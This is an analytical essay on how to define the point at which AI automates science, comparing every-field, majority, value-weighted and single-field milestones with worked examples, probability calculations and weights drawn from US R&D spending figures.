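# Every field, most fields or one: how to define the point at which AI automates science

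## What a science-automation milestone is, and four ways to define one

A science-automation milestone is a stated condition under which AI counts as having automated scientific research. Forecasters estimate when it will be met, much as they might forecast the year in which the world's population reaches ten billion. Everyone agrees on what a population of ten billion means, but forecasters agree much less on what would count as automated science. One may picture a world in which no discipline needs a human scientist, while another pictures a single company whose software does the company's AI research. Their dates can then be far apart even if both expect exactly the same sequence of events.

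The reason for picking out science, rather than law or trucking, is economic. An economy can grow by adding workers and machines, but a second factory of the same design adds only one more factory's worth of goods. A better design improves every factory that adopts it, because copying a design doesn't use it up. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* explains that, in standard models of growth through research, doubling every input therefore more than doubles output, since a larger economy also produces more innovation. Investors can buy more machines within months, but people are also an input, and the number who might have ideas grows only as fast as the population. Software that could do researchers' work would remove that limit, because anyone with enough computers could run more copies of it.

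In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued that the pace of innovation still depended on a slowly growing number of humans. Computers already helped, but they could not do everything needed to have new ideas and to make more and better computers. He half-jokingly called the technology that would remove this dependence on humans PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement".

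Magnus Vinding, a writer on ethics and co-founder of the Center for Reducing Suffering, disputes that human minds are the scarce input. He regards them as one bottleneck among many, alongside energy, manufacturing and specialised equipment. He points out that human brains are no larger than they were 20,000 years ago, and that the change since then has been in tools and shared knowledge. If he is right, replacing human researchers matters less than Karnofsky supposes, however carefully anyone defines it.

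### What counts as PASTA

Karnofsky's definition covers AI that can "essentially automate all of the human activities needed to speed up" science and technology. This could be one system or many, but he expected many, with some AIs writing papers or designing experiments, others judging the results, and "manager" AIs assigning the work. He defined it this way partly to avoid arguments over artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities. He thought something narrower would be enough to transform the world.

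This describes a technology well enough, but it works less well as a definition of an event with a date. "All of the human activities" sounds like every field, so AI would not meet the definition while ecologists still had to do their own fieldwork. "Essentially" loosens the requirement by an unspecified amount. One reader might allow people to keep one task in a thousand, and another might allow one in ten. Elsewhere in the same essay, Karnofsky is stricter and imagines a set of AIs able to do "everything" in science and technology that once required a human.

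The phrase "to speed up" doesn't specify an amount, and the amount determines how many activities need to be automated. Automating literature search alone would be enough to speed science up slightly, but a hundredfold speed-up might require automating nearly everything. Karnofsky gives a reason to think the list of needed activities could be short. He argues that AIs merely as good as humans at making more such AIs could set off an explosion of progress, and on that reading the field that matters is AI research.

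In a comment on Karnofsky's *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* (2021), a later essay in the same series, Vinding pointed out that Karnofsky had not specified the size of the speed-up. It might be marginal or orders of magnitude, he wrote, and Karnofsky seemed in places to assume the second. Vinding also thought that full automation need not bring a sudden change. Machines already do most of the calculation, simulation and illustration in science, so a scientist from an earlier century might say that science was already largely automated. Going from 90 to 99 percent automation could likewise take years, with progress continuing at a familiar pace.

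Karnofsky replied that some degree of automation would make scientific progress dramatically faster than anyone has ever seen. He based this mainly on a feedback loop, in which AIs produce ideas and those ideas lead to more AIs, and on the power of the specific technologies that might result. He did not present the claim as self-evident or tightly proven.

Karnofsky and Vinding disagree less than their exchange suggests. Karnofsky replies that a threshold exists somewhere, and Vinding objects that nobody has located it, which a forecaster would need to do to name a year. They still disagree about the final stage of automation. Going from 90 to 99 percent is a small increase in what machines do, but it cuts the work left for people to a tenth of what it was. Whether that matters depends on how much the remaining human work was delaying everything else.

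Vinding had a similar complaint about "transformative AI", Karnofsky's broader term for AI powerful enough to bring a qualitatively different future. Vinding argued that the term was so vague that forecasting the year such AI would arrive made little sense, since nobody could say afterwards whether the forecast had come true. Karnofsky accepted that he could not simply ask superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, to forecast it. He kept the term because he knew no better way to refer to something he considered important.

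A forecaster can define the milestone by a condition that outsiders could check, such as AI being able to replace 99 percent of the jobs that people now do entirely remotely. Someone who wants to know how long remains to make AI safe, though, must also forecast how that date relates to the deadline. Defining the milestone by its effects, such as "whatever degree of automation makes science ten times faster", avoids this second forecast. But nobody can confirm that such a milestone has been reached until the effects have arrived, and even then people may disagree about how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

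### Fields, automation and medians

A field is a body of research whose practitioners share enough questions, methods and training to judge one another's work. Number theory and soil science are examples. The boundaries between fields are conventional. Chemistry can be one field or thirty, depending on the list, so anyone who counts fields has to say which list they are using.

AI automates a field when AI systems, with the instruments and robots they control, can do all the research that people in that field did at some stated date, at least as well and as cheaply, and without human help. The definition includes a date because of Vinding's example of a scientist from an earlier century. People tend to stop thinking of a task as research once a machine does it. Few astronomers today would call calculating an orbit by hand part of their job, though their predecessors spent months on it. If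 the list of tasks keeps changing to cover whatever people still do, a field may never count as fully automated.

Defining the milestone by what AI can do, rather than what it does, is also a choice. A field might meet this condition while its laboratories still employ people out of habit, distrust of machines or legal obligation. The point at which machines actually do the work will come later, and depends on institutions as well as technology.

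One person's median forecast is the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. It is not the date on which they expect the event, since they see a 50% chance that it will happen later, or possibly never. A group's median is usually the middle value of its members' medians. If five forecasters' medians are 4, 7, 12, 30 and 80 years away, the group's median is 12 years, and it stays at 12 if the most sceptical member switches from 80 years to never. Two groups can therefore share a median but disagree widely about the chance of a long wait.

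### How many fields, and how completely

Much confusion about automated science comes from treating two thresholds as one: how many fields AI must automate, and how completely it must automate each.

Suppose that science consists of ten fields of equal size. In one possible world, AI does all the work in nine of them and none in the tenth. In another, AI does 90 percent of the work in every field. AI has automated 90 percent of science in both worlds, but nine fields can run without human researchers in the first, while all ten still need them in the second. If a field counts as automated only when AI can do all of its work, the count is nine in the first world and zero in the second. Lowering the standard to 90 percent of the work raises the second world's count from zero to ten, even though the AI is the same.

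The completeness of automation is hard to measure even within one field, because it depends on what is counted. According to Carnegie Mellon University, laboratory systems have carried out large numbers of experiments by themselves for decades, and genome sequencing and drug screening came to depend on them, while a human scientist typically chose which experiments to do. In such work, machines performed almost all the experiments but made hardly any of the decisions about what to try next.

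Letting software make that choice closes part of the gap. In a "closed-loop" system, the results of one experiment determine the next without human intervention. But OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* noted that such systems still needed a way to check hypotheses and models in context and reject bad ones. Ideally, they would also be able to draw inspiration from accidents, as human scientists do. A task list based on laboratory manuals would probably omit that last ability, because accidents are unplanned.

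The difference between the two thresholds also explains why Karnofsky largely agreed with his critics about completeness when he revisited his argument in *Weak point in "most important century"*. He conceded that automating 99 percent of what progress requires might have far less effect than automating all of it. AI might propose experiments without being able to run them, or run them and then have to wait for a regulator's permission, and the missing one percent would hold up the rest. He thought that people could keep a few tasks without slowing progress much, but only a small and limited set.

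Karnofsky argued that extreme automation need not extend to the whole economy if AI could develop ever more efficient computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes to build more computers where energy and metal are plentiful. This definition sets a very demanding standard for each of a handful of fields, and it covers far less than "all of the human activities" on the most natural reading of those words. The argument therefore depends mostly on which fields are chosen. Karnofsky acknowledged that he had not shown in detail how AI would get past the bottlenecks, and a sceptic can fairly ask whether better solar panels depend on materials science, and materials science on another field missing from the list.

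### The four definitions

A forecaster can settle the question of number in four main ways, and each suits a different purpose.

- Under an every-field definition, also called a weakest-link definition, AI reaches the milestone only when it automates the last field, which suits the question of when science could continue without any human researchers.
- A majority definition puts the milestone at the point where AI has automated more than half of all fields, or some other stated share, and it is the natural choice for asking when automated research will be the normal case across the sciences.
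- With a value-weighted definition, AI reaches the milestone when the fields or tasks it has automated make up a stated share of research, each counted by its economic weight, and this fits the question of when automation will cover most of the research that the economy depends on.
- A single-field definition requires the automation of one named field, usually AI research, and is most useful for asking when AI might begin to drive its own improvement.

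PASTA does not fit any one of the four definitions exactly. The phrase "all of the human activities" matches the every-field definition, but Karnofsky's later list of solar panels and robots is closer to the single-field one. He does not say how large the speed-up would be, so PASTA could also fit the other two.

Each of the four definitions also leaves open how completely AI must automate a field, so forecasters of AI research sometimes give separate dates for several degrees of automation. The degree required can even reverse which milestone is harder to reach. If AI did 90 percent of the work in every field, it would meet a majority definition that accepts 90 percent but not a single-field definition that requires AI to do everything.

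## Every field or most fields: how the counting rule moves the date

In this example, AI automates ten fields of research one after another. The dates are invented to show the arithmetic and are not anyone's forecast.

| Field | Year in which AI automates it | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2027 | 1 |
| Software | 2028 | 2 |
| AI research | 2029 | 3 |
| Chip design | 2031 | 4 |
| Chemistry | 2033 | 5 |
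| Materials science | 2034 | 6 |
| Biology | 2036 | 7 |
| Social science | 2042 | 8 |
| Clinical medicine | 2045 | 9 |
| Ecology | 2050 | 10 |

The same forecast gives dates up to 21 years apart, depending on the definition. If AI must automate every field, it reaches the milestone in 2050, when it automates ecology. If it must automate more than half of the fields, which here means six, the date is 2034, when it automates the sixth, materials science. If the milestone is AI research alone, the date is 2029.

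The every-field date is always the latest date on the list. The majority date is the median or just after it, and requiring a larger share of fields moves it later. A threshold of 70 percent gives 2036, 80 percent gives 2042 and 90 percent gives 2045. Someone who uses "most fields" to mean 80 percent will name a date eight years later than someone who means 60 percent.

Suppose we add an eleventh field, research on human ageing that follows the same people for decades, and AI automates it in 2060. The every-field date moves from 2050 to 2060. The majority date doesn't move, because six is still more than half of eleven. A twelfth field with the same date would raise the number of fields needed to seven, but move the majority date only to 2036.

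Disagreement about a field already on the list has a similar effect. If one person expects AI to automate ecology in 2050 and another expects it in 2090, their every-field dates are forty years apart even if they agree about everything else. If one of them thinks AI will never automate ecology, their every-field date is never. In either case, both still give 2034 as the majority date. Even if materials science, the middle field, slipped from 2034 to 2070, the majority date would move by only two years, because biology would become the sixth field.

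### Who draws up the list

The ten fields above are an arbitrary selection, and a real forecast needs a list that other people will accept. One candidate is the OECD's *Fields of Research and Development classification (FORD)* (2015), which has six broad fields and 42 sub-fields. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, maintains it for statisticians to sort research spending and staff by subject. A majority is four of the six broad fields or 22 of the 42 sub-fields, and the two counts can differ greatly. If AI automated all but one of the sub-fields in each broad field, it would have automated 36 of the 42 sub-fields but no broad field in full.

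Some entries also make little sense as milestones. The British Council's *OECD Disciplines*, a copy of an earlier version of the list, divides the natural sciences into seven sub-fields, including mathematics and "other natural sciences". Statisticians need that last category because they have to put every project somewhere. But an every-field definition based on this list would require someone to say when AI had automated "other natural sciences", which nobody could do.

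Lists of fields also grow. The Australian Research Council's *ANZSRC review outcomes paper* (2020) traces the size of a more detailed classification shared by Australia and New Zealand. At the finest level, the Australian list that preceded it had 898 subjects in 1998, and the joint list had 1,238 fields in 2008 and 1,967 in 2020. The number of entries needed for a majority therefore rose from 450 to 984 in 22 years, but this doesn't mean that automating most of science became twice as hard.

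When the thousands of suggestions for the 2020 list conflicted, the reviewers gave most weight to academies, deans' councils and similar bodies, and then to signs that researchers had organised around a topic, such as conferences and institutes. They used publication volumes sparingly. A small discipline with an active association could therefore end up with as many entries as a much larger one. The reviewers also looked for a better way to classify interdisciplinary research but found none that would work, so users may assign several codes to one project.

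Users then adapt official lists. According to Dimensions' *What is the background behind the Fields of Research (FoR) classification system?*, the research database dropped one division and the "other" categories from the Australian and New Zealand list, which cut the number of groups at the middle level from 213 to 171. A majority therefore requires 86 groups instead of 107.

Splitting one field into several can change the majority date even when beliefs about AI stay the same. In the invented example, suppose five smaller fields, such as number theory and geometry, replace mathematics, all with the date 2027. There are then 14 fields, a majority is eight, and the eighth-earliest date is 2031, so the majority date moves from 2034 to 2031. Splitting clinical medicine into five fields instead, all with the date 2045, moves the majority date to 2042. Someone who wanted an early or a late milestone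 could choose between dates eleven years apart by redrawing the boundaries.

The every-field date stays at 2050 in both cases. AI has automated a field only when it has automated every part of it, so a field's date is always the date of its slowest part. The every-field date can move only if someone adds research that no entry covered before, as with the study of ageing.

Fixing the list before looking at any results is a partial remedy. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which sets out criteria for judging claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI), credits one definition for this. Psychologists had already specified its ten domains, so nobody could narrow them to a favourable subset after seeing a system's results without declaring a revision. Even so, a forecaster can choose at the outset between a list of 42 entries and one of 1,967, with a fair idea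 of which will give the earlier date.

### From dates to probabilities

Forecasters are rarely sure of a date, and uncertainty usually widens the gap between the two definitions. Suppose that AI has a 90 percent chance of automating each of ten fields by some year. Suppose also that the fields are independent, so that knowing what happened in one wouldn't help anyone predict another. The chance that AI automates all ten is then

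$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35.$$

To find the chance of at least six, add up the chances of exactly six, seven, eight, nine and ten:

$$\sum_{k=6}^{10} \binom{10}{k}\, 0.9^{k}\, 0.1^{10-k} \approx 0.998.$$

So the same beliefs make the every-field milestone unlikely and the majority milestone almost certain. If the fields are instead perfectly correlated, AI automates either all of them or none. Both milestones then have a 90 percent chance, and the choice of definition makes no difference.

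In an intermediate case, AI has a 5 percent chance of stalling in every field at once, perhaps because of a ban or a collapse in investment. If it doesn't stall, the fields are independent. Each field's overall chance stays at 90 percent.

| How the ten fields are related | Chance of all ten | Chance of at least six |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 35% | over 99% |
| 5% chance of a shared stall, otherwise independent | 55% | 95% |
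| Perfectly correlated | 90% | 90% |

If a forecaster knows nothing about how the fields are related, the chance of reaching the every-field milestone could be anywhere from 0 to 90 percent. It would be 0 if exactly one field was certain to fail, but each was equally likely to be the one, which would still give each field a 90 percent chance of success. The majority milestone fails only if at least five fields fail. Since one field fails on average, that can happen at most one time in five, so the chance of success is at least 80 percent however the fields are related.

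With fifty independent fields at 90 percent each, the chance of all fifty is about half a percent. That figure is so low because the forecaster has changed their beliefs along with the list, so it doesn't contradict the earlier finding that splitting fields leaves the every-field date unchanged. If someone gives chemistry a 90 percent chance and then splits it into five independent parts, each part must have a chance of about 98 percent, because five chances of 98 percent multiply to roughly 90. Fifty fields at that level have the same 35 percent chance as the original ten. People who estimate small fields one at a time may mistakenly keep writing "90 percent" out of habit.

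Reading an every-field forecast off a list of medians is a similar mistake. Suppose the dates in the invented example are medians, so that AI has a 50 percent chance of automating ecology by 2050. Suppose also that the chances for clinical medicine and social science by that year are 60 and 70 percent, and that the three fields are independent. The chance that AI has automated all three by 2050 is only 21 percent, before counting the other seven fields, so the median date for the every-field milestone is well after 2050. That date can never be earlier than the latest median on the list, and it equals that median only in special cases, such as perfect correlation.

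Real fields lie somewhere between independence and perfect correlation. They use the same AI models and supply of computing power, so a breakthrough or a slump in AI would affect all of them, but they test ideas in different ways. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) argues that as AI makes new hypotheses almost free, the cost of physical testing becomes the main constraint, and that this cost varies greatly between disciplines. A computer can check a proof, while a new drug may need a decade of testing, and the inflation-adjusted cost of developing one has roughly doubled every nine years. A theory in particle physics may need time at a facility such as the Large Hadron Collider.

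The same researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, therefore think that progress may be "highly jagged", with faster progress in fields whose results a computer can verify. They also say that success in one area could slow another. If AI designs treatments for ever narrower groups of patients, each clinical trial will have fewer people to recruit from and may take longer. On this view, progress in mathematics and software is closely correlated, but clinical medicine and other fields near the end of the list each have their own obstacles, so AI is less likely to have automated every field on the list by any given year.

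### Scores between the weakest field and the strongest

Counting fields treats each one as either automated or not. The alternative is to give each field a score, such as the percentage of its research that AI can do, and to combine the scores. Mathematicians have a formula, the power mean, that covers many ways of combining them:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

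Here n is the number of fields, x_i is the score of field i, and the exponent p determines how far a high score in one field can make up for a low score in another. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores weigh more heavily. The result approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, equals the harmonic mean at p = −1, and approaches the lowest score as p falls without limit. As p rises without limit, it approaches the highest score.

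Suppose AI can do all the research in nine of ten fields and 10 percent in the tenth. The average across fields is 91 percent, the geometric mean is 79, the harmonic mean is 53, the minimum is 10 and the maximum is 100. If AI could instead do 91 percent of the research in every field, all five figures would be 91.

Two papers from 2025 disagree on which exponent to use, although they score general intelligence rather than science. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) divides human cognition into ten domains, including reasoning, mathematics and long-term memory storage, and gives each a tenth of the total score. An AI that scores 100 percent matches a well-educated adult and counts as AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 percent, and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 percent, with full marks in mathematics and zero in long-term memory storage.

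In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to the equal weights. He notes that a system could earn nine points for fast processing even if it could not retain new information between sessions. Hendrycks and colleagues had already warned that a system could score 90 percent overall and still have something like amnesia, and they recommended publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

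Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, responds to the same problem by averaging the power mean over every exponent from −1 to 1. GPT-5's score drops from 58 percent on the ordinary average (a point above the original figure) to 24 percent, and GPT-4's drops from 27 to 7. Fourati supports the lower figures by pointing out that GPT-5 scored between 10 and 18 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a hard reasoning test. This is weak support, because a percentage on one test has no fixed relation to a percentage on another.

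Scores become fragile as the averaging rule gets closer to taking the minimum. GPT-5's geometric mean in Fourati's calculation is 16 percent. Strictly, it should be zero, because a single zero score makes the geometric mean zero, but Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, and a smaller one would have given a lower result. If GPT-5's memory score rose from 0 to 30 percent, its ordinary average would rise by three points, while its geometric mean would rise from 16 to about 54 percent. Fourati rejects the pure minimum for a related reason, which is that it registers progress only in the weakest domain.

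The exponent matters much less when the threshold is 100 percent. No score can exceed 100, so the average reaches 100 only when every score does, and the same is true of the geometric and harmonic means. Hendrycks and colleagues' condition for AGI, an average of 100, therefore requires full marks in every domain. The choice of exponent still affects how close AI appears to be and the date of any milestone below 100 percent, such as "AI can do 90 percent of research".

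A majority definition doesn't correspond to any exponent. It depends only on how many fields pass the standard, not on how far the others fall short. If six of ten fields pass, the count is the same whether AI can do 99 percent of the work in the other four or none of it.

### The wording of real milestones

People who announce milestones seldom specify a list of fields or the share of them required. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes "powerful AI" in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* as more intelligent than a Nobel laureate in "most relevant fields: biology, programming, math, engineering, writing, etc." He was repeating a definition from an earlier essay.

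This looks like a majority definition, but it's hard to apply. If "most" refers to the five named fields, three would be enough, and AI could qualify on programming, mathematics and writing without knowing any biology. The "etc." suggests a longer list, but readers have to guess what else is on it. "Relevant" causes more trouble, because it allows someone to leave out a field in which AI does badly by calling it irrelevant. So two people could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether powerful AI had arrived.

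Amodei's standard for each field also differs from automation, because he is describing intelligence and allows that his AI might have to wait for the physical world to respond. An AI could be smarter than any Nobel laureate in medicine while the drugs it designed still needed years of trials in patients. In the same essay, Amodei writes that if current trends continue, AI will be better than humans at "essentially everything" within a few years. That is close to an every-field claim, and he dates it only slightly later than when he thinks powerful AI might arrive. Such a small gap makes sense for someone who expects one general system to improve at everything together, and so assumes that the fields are highly correlated.

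Similar phrases are common elsewhere. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list definitions that require AI to do "most economically valuable work" or "virtually all cognitive tasks". They point out that the first phrase doesn't specify which tasks qualify or what "most" means. The technical term "high-level machine intelligence" has been defined using both counting rules. In one survey they cite, it means AI that can carry out most human professions as well as a typical person, while in others it means machines that outperform people at every task.

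Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, argues in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that people interpret words like "virtually all" in very different ways. She proposes asking instead whether AI systems, with their chips, power plants and robots, could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. This test works like an every-field definition but doesn't need a list of fields. AIs would fail it if they couldn't do even one necessary task, such as repairing the power grid, but they wouldn't have to be able to do research that they didn't need for their own survival. Cotra admits that there would probably be an ambiguous period in which people still did a few tasks and nobody knew how hard it would be to replace those people.

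### Mathematics in late 2026

Mathematics is the obvious field in which to test both definitions, because AI has advanced further there than in almost any other science. De Toffoli and Duede recount the year's results in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. In May 2026, AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years. In September, OpenAI released a proof that resolved the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. In October, OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of other open questions.

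On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that many mathematicians considered the most important open problem in their subject. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). By the next day, it had passed the checks of the organisations responsible for Lean.

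The Riemann proof doesn't show that AI has automated mathematics in the full sense defined earlier. Alpöge worked on the proof too, although *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Besides proving things, mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking and explain their answers to one another.

Explanation has lagged behind proof. Romero reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) that Alpöge's attempt to produce a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". A month earlier, AI had proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Human experts did unpack that proof, as Quanta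 Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports.

De Toffoli and Duede go further and argue that a proof must give people insight, so an unintelligible one hardly counts as a proof. Even if we reject that view, part of the work remains. A checked proof establishes that the theorem is true, and proving theorems was a large part of what mathematicians did in, say, 2020. But they also explained theorems, and AI had not yet done that for the Riemann hypothesis.

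Mathematicians may now come to value explanation more. McBurnett cites a lecture in which the mathematician Terence Tao said that his profession should focus less on generating proofs and more on digesting them. If the definition of the field changed to match, the milestone could stay out of reach. Defining the field as it stood in 2020 prevents this.

People still prove theorems, but that has little bearing on the question either. APPSO's *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026) reports that within hours of Alpöge's announcement, the president of the American Mathematical Society posted a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Alessandro Maria Masullo had worked on it for twelve years without AI. Even if the draft is correct, it shows only that people can still do such work, while the definition depends on whether AI can.

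Mathematics adds nothing to either count yet under a strict standard. If proving hard theorems is enough, it adds one sub-field to the OECD count, and a majority would need 21 more. Neither standard changes the every-field date, because nobody expected mathematics to be the last field.

The majority date in the invented example doesn't move either. If AI automates mathematics in 2026 instead of 2027, materials science is still the sixth field to be automated, in 2034. That would be true even if AI automated all five earlier fields tomorrow. AI could therefore produce historic results in mathematics without changing either date.

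Success in one field should still change what a forecaster believes about others. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts put the chance that AI would solve one of the million-dollar problems by 2040 at 81 percent, while another quarter put it at 30 percent. AI solved one within a year or so. Anyone who gave 30 percent has good reason to reconsider their other estimates, particularly for fields in which a computer can check the results.

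How far each date moves depends on which estimates change. If the forecaster moves the estimates for chemistry and materials science three years earlier, because simulation can do part of the testing, the majority date moves from 2034 to 2031. The every-field date remains 2050 until the forecaster also changes the estimate for ecology, and a proof about prime numbers is poor evidence for changing that estimate.

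### The case for each rule

Supporters of an every-field definition can say that it matches the ordinary meaning of "AI automates science." If people still have to do the research in clinical medicine, AI has not automated science, however many other fields it has taken over. The definition is also hard to manipulate, because nobody can bring the date forward by splitting up the easy fields or choosing a convenient share of fields as the threshold.

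The usual reply is that a small field shouldn't be able to hold up the milestone for decades. In the invented example, AI would automate nine of the ten fields by 2045, and the world might have changed beyond recognition by then, but the every-field milestone wouldn't be reached until 2050. If AI never automated one of the fields on the list, the milestone would never be reached. A supporter of the every-field rule can answer that even a small field may have large effects, because other research may depend on it. Counting fields can't settle whether it does, because that depends on how fields rely on one another.

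A majority definition suits someone who wants a forecast that doesn't depend much on disagreements about individual fields. Two forecasters can disagree completely about ecology, or about whether some branch of anthropology will always need human researchers, and still agree on when AI will do most kinds of research. The date is also likely to come soon enough for people to use it to correct their other forecasts.

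A majority of fields can be automated while whole areas of science are left out. By 2034 in the invented example, AI has automated mathematics, software, AI research, chip design, chemistry and materials science, none of which is mainly about living things or people. It would be accurate to say that AI had automated most of science, even though human researchers were still doing all the work on disease. Requiring a majority within each of the OECD's six broad fields would fix this, because progress in engineering couldn't make up for a lack of it in medicine. But it would also bring back some of the weakness of the every-field rule, since the slowest of the six would set the date.

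Both rules give a discipline with a few hundred researchers the same weight as one with hundreds of thousands. The Australian and New Zealand list shows that the number of entries can have little to do with the amount of research behind them.

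## Counting research by economic value

A value-weighted definition gives each field a weight equal to its share of the economic value of all research, so a tiny discipline no longer counts as much as a huge one. AI reaches the milestone in the first year t in which the weights of the fields it has automated add up to a stated share:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, a_i(t) \ge \theta$$

Here w_i is the weight of field i, and the weights sum to 100 percent. a_i(t) is 1 if AI has automated field i by year t and 0 if it hasn't, and θ is the threshold, such as 50 or 90 percent. If every field has the same weight, the formula counts fields. If the threshold is 100 percent, it gives the every-field date for any weights, as long as none is zero.

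Suppose the ten fields in the invented example have the following weights.

| Field | Year in which AI automates it | Weight (%) | Running total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2027 | 1 | 1 |
| Software | 2028 | 20 | 21 |
| AI research | 2029 | 10 | 31 |
| Chip design | 2031 | 12 | 43 |
| Chemistry | 2033 | 8 | 51 |
| Materials science | 2034 | 6 | 57 |
| Biology | 2036 | 12 | 69 |
| Social science | 2042 | 3 | 72 |
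| Clinical medicine | 2045 | 26 | 98 |
| Ecology | 2050 | 2 | 100 |

AI reaches the 50 percent mark in 2033, when it automates chemistry, and the 90 percent mark in 2045, when it automates clinical medicine. Clinical medicine accounts for most of the twelve-year gap because it makes up 26 percent of the total, and the other nine fields add up to only 74 percent. Every threshold from 73 to 98 percent gives the same date, 2045.

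Weighting prevents a small field from delaying the milestone, but it allows a large one to do so. If AI never automates ecology, the 90 percent mark stays at 2045. If AI automates clinical medicine in 2070 instead of 2045, the 90 percent mark also moves to 2070, whereas a threshold of nine fields out of ten would be met in 2050, when ecology became the ninth. The 50 percent mark stays at 2033 in both cases.

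When fields are weighted by economic value, people can no longer get the date they want by redrawing the boundaries between them. If mathematics is split into five small fields, they share its 1 percent, and neither mark moves. But the date can still depend on whether a forecaster weights whole fields or tasks. Suppose that by 2036 AI can do 85 percent of the work in clinical medicine, such as designing treatments and analysing scans, while people still run the trials. A forecaster who weights whole fields counts none of this work. One who weights tasks adds 22 points to the 69 from other fields, and announces the 90 percent mark nine years earlier.

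### Where the weights come from

Research spending is the easiest weight to find, because governments collect the figures. A field that receives 20 percent of all research money gets 20 percent of the weight, on the assumption that funders spend more where they expect more valuable results. But spending can also rise because research has become harder. Rising drug development costs, for instance, increase the weight of medical research even if each new drug is worth no more than the last.

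Someone could instead weight each field by the value of the goods and services it supports, because a 1 percent improvement is worth more in a large industry than in a small one. This works badly for large industries that research can do little to improve, such as hairdressing.

A field's past contribution to productivity growth comes closer to measuring progress. Economists usually estimate total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour, machinery and other inputs combined. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes estimates by industry in *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries*. These estimates are hard to turn into weights for fields of research. If faster chips make warehouses more efficient, the gain appears in the figures for warehousing, and someone has to work out how much to credit to chip design. The weights would also describe the past, when different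 fields may have been making the fastest progress.

The remaining option is to weight a field by its spillovers, the benefits its ideas bring to other fields. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) gives the example of the Hubble Space Telescope, whose first images were blurred by a fault in its mirror. Scientists sharpened them with existing algorithms, which doctors later adopted for early screening. A weight based on spending would count only what the astronomers' work cost, while a spillover weight would also count part of the benefit to patients.

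In *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation*, Liu and Ma (2021) used patent citations, which show the earlier inventions that a new one draws on, to map such borrowing worldwide. They then asked how a planner should divide a research budget between sectors, such as semiconductors and consumer electronics. They found that a planner who valued long-term growth should spend more on sectors that are central to the network. The case for this is weaker in a country that gets many of its ideas from abroad, so a field's spillover weight can differ between countries.

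The size of the effect is uncertain. In 2021, Liu and Ma estimated that the United States could raise welfare by more than 19.6 percent if it allocated research as efficiently as Japan, the best of the advanced economies on their measure. A later version, *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation* (2025), puts the gain from improving the US allocation at 8 percent. Patent citations are also a poor guide to fields that rarely produce patents. Nobody can patent a theorem, so pure mathematics may look less useful by this measure than it is.

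Changing the weights moves a milestone only if it shifts value between fields that AI automates before the milestone's date and fields that it automates afterwards. Suppose a forecaster decides that 10 of clinical medicine's 26 points belong to software and chip design, because medicine draws so much on them. The running total then reaches 53 percent in 2031, so the 50 percent mark moves two years earlier. Shifting ten points from software to chip design would not move the mark, since AI automates both before 2033. The 90 percent mark is harder to move, because clinical medicine's weight would have to fall to 8 percent before AI could reach that mark without automating medicine.

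### Research spending in the United States

American organisations carried out $937 billion of research and development (R&D) in 2023, according to *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), the federal agency that collects these figures. NCSES estimates $993 billion for 2024. Businesses carried out $722 billion of R&D in 2023, which NCSES's *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion* breaks down by type and industry. The non-profit organisation SSTI reports a newer business total of $765 billion for 2024 in *Useful Stats*, but without a breakdown by industry.

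A handful of industries would dominate any weights based on this spending. The think tank CSIS, in *Innovation Lightbulb*, singles out pharmaceuticals, computer and electronic products, information technology, and computer systems design from the 2021 figures. ITIF's *While Federal R&D Shrinks, Business R&D Is Booming* (2025) puts pharmaceuticals alone at 17 percent of business R&D. Food manufacturers, by contrast, paid for $5.5 billion of their own research in 2023, less than 1 percent of what all companies spent on their own research, according to NCSES's *Domestic R&D paid for and performed by the company*.

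In 2022, AI research made up $37 billion, or 5 percent, of business R&D, against 17 percent for biotechnology, according to NSF's *New report shows China science enterprise on the rise*. With those weights, automating all AI research would have added only five percentage points to a value-weighted total. AI's share has probably risen since. The St. Louis Fed's *The Changing Face of U.S. Corporate R&D Investment* (2026) describes AI-related spending as surging, although software and biotechnology still dominate.

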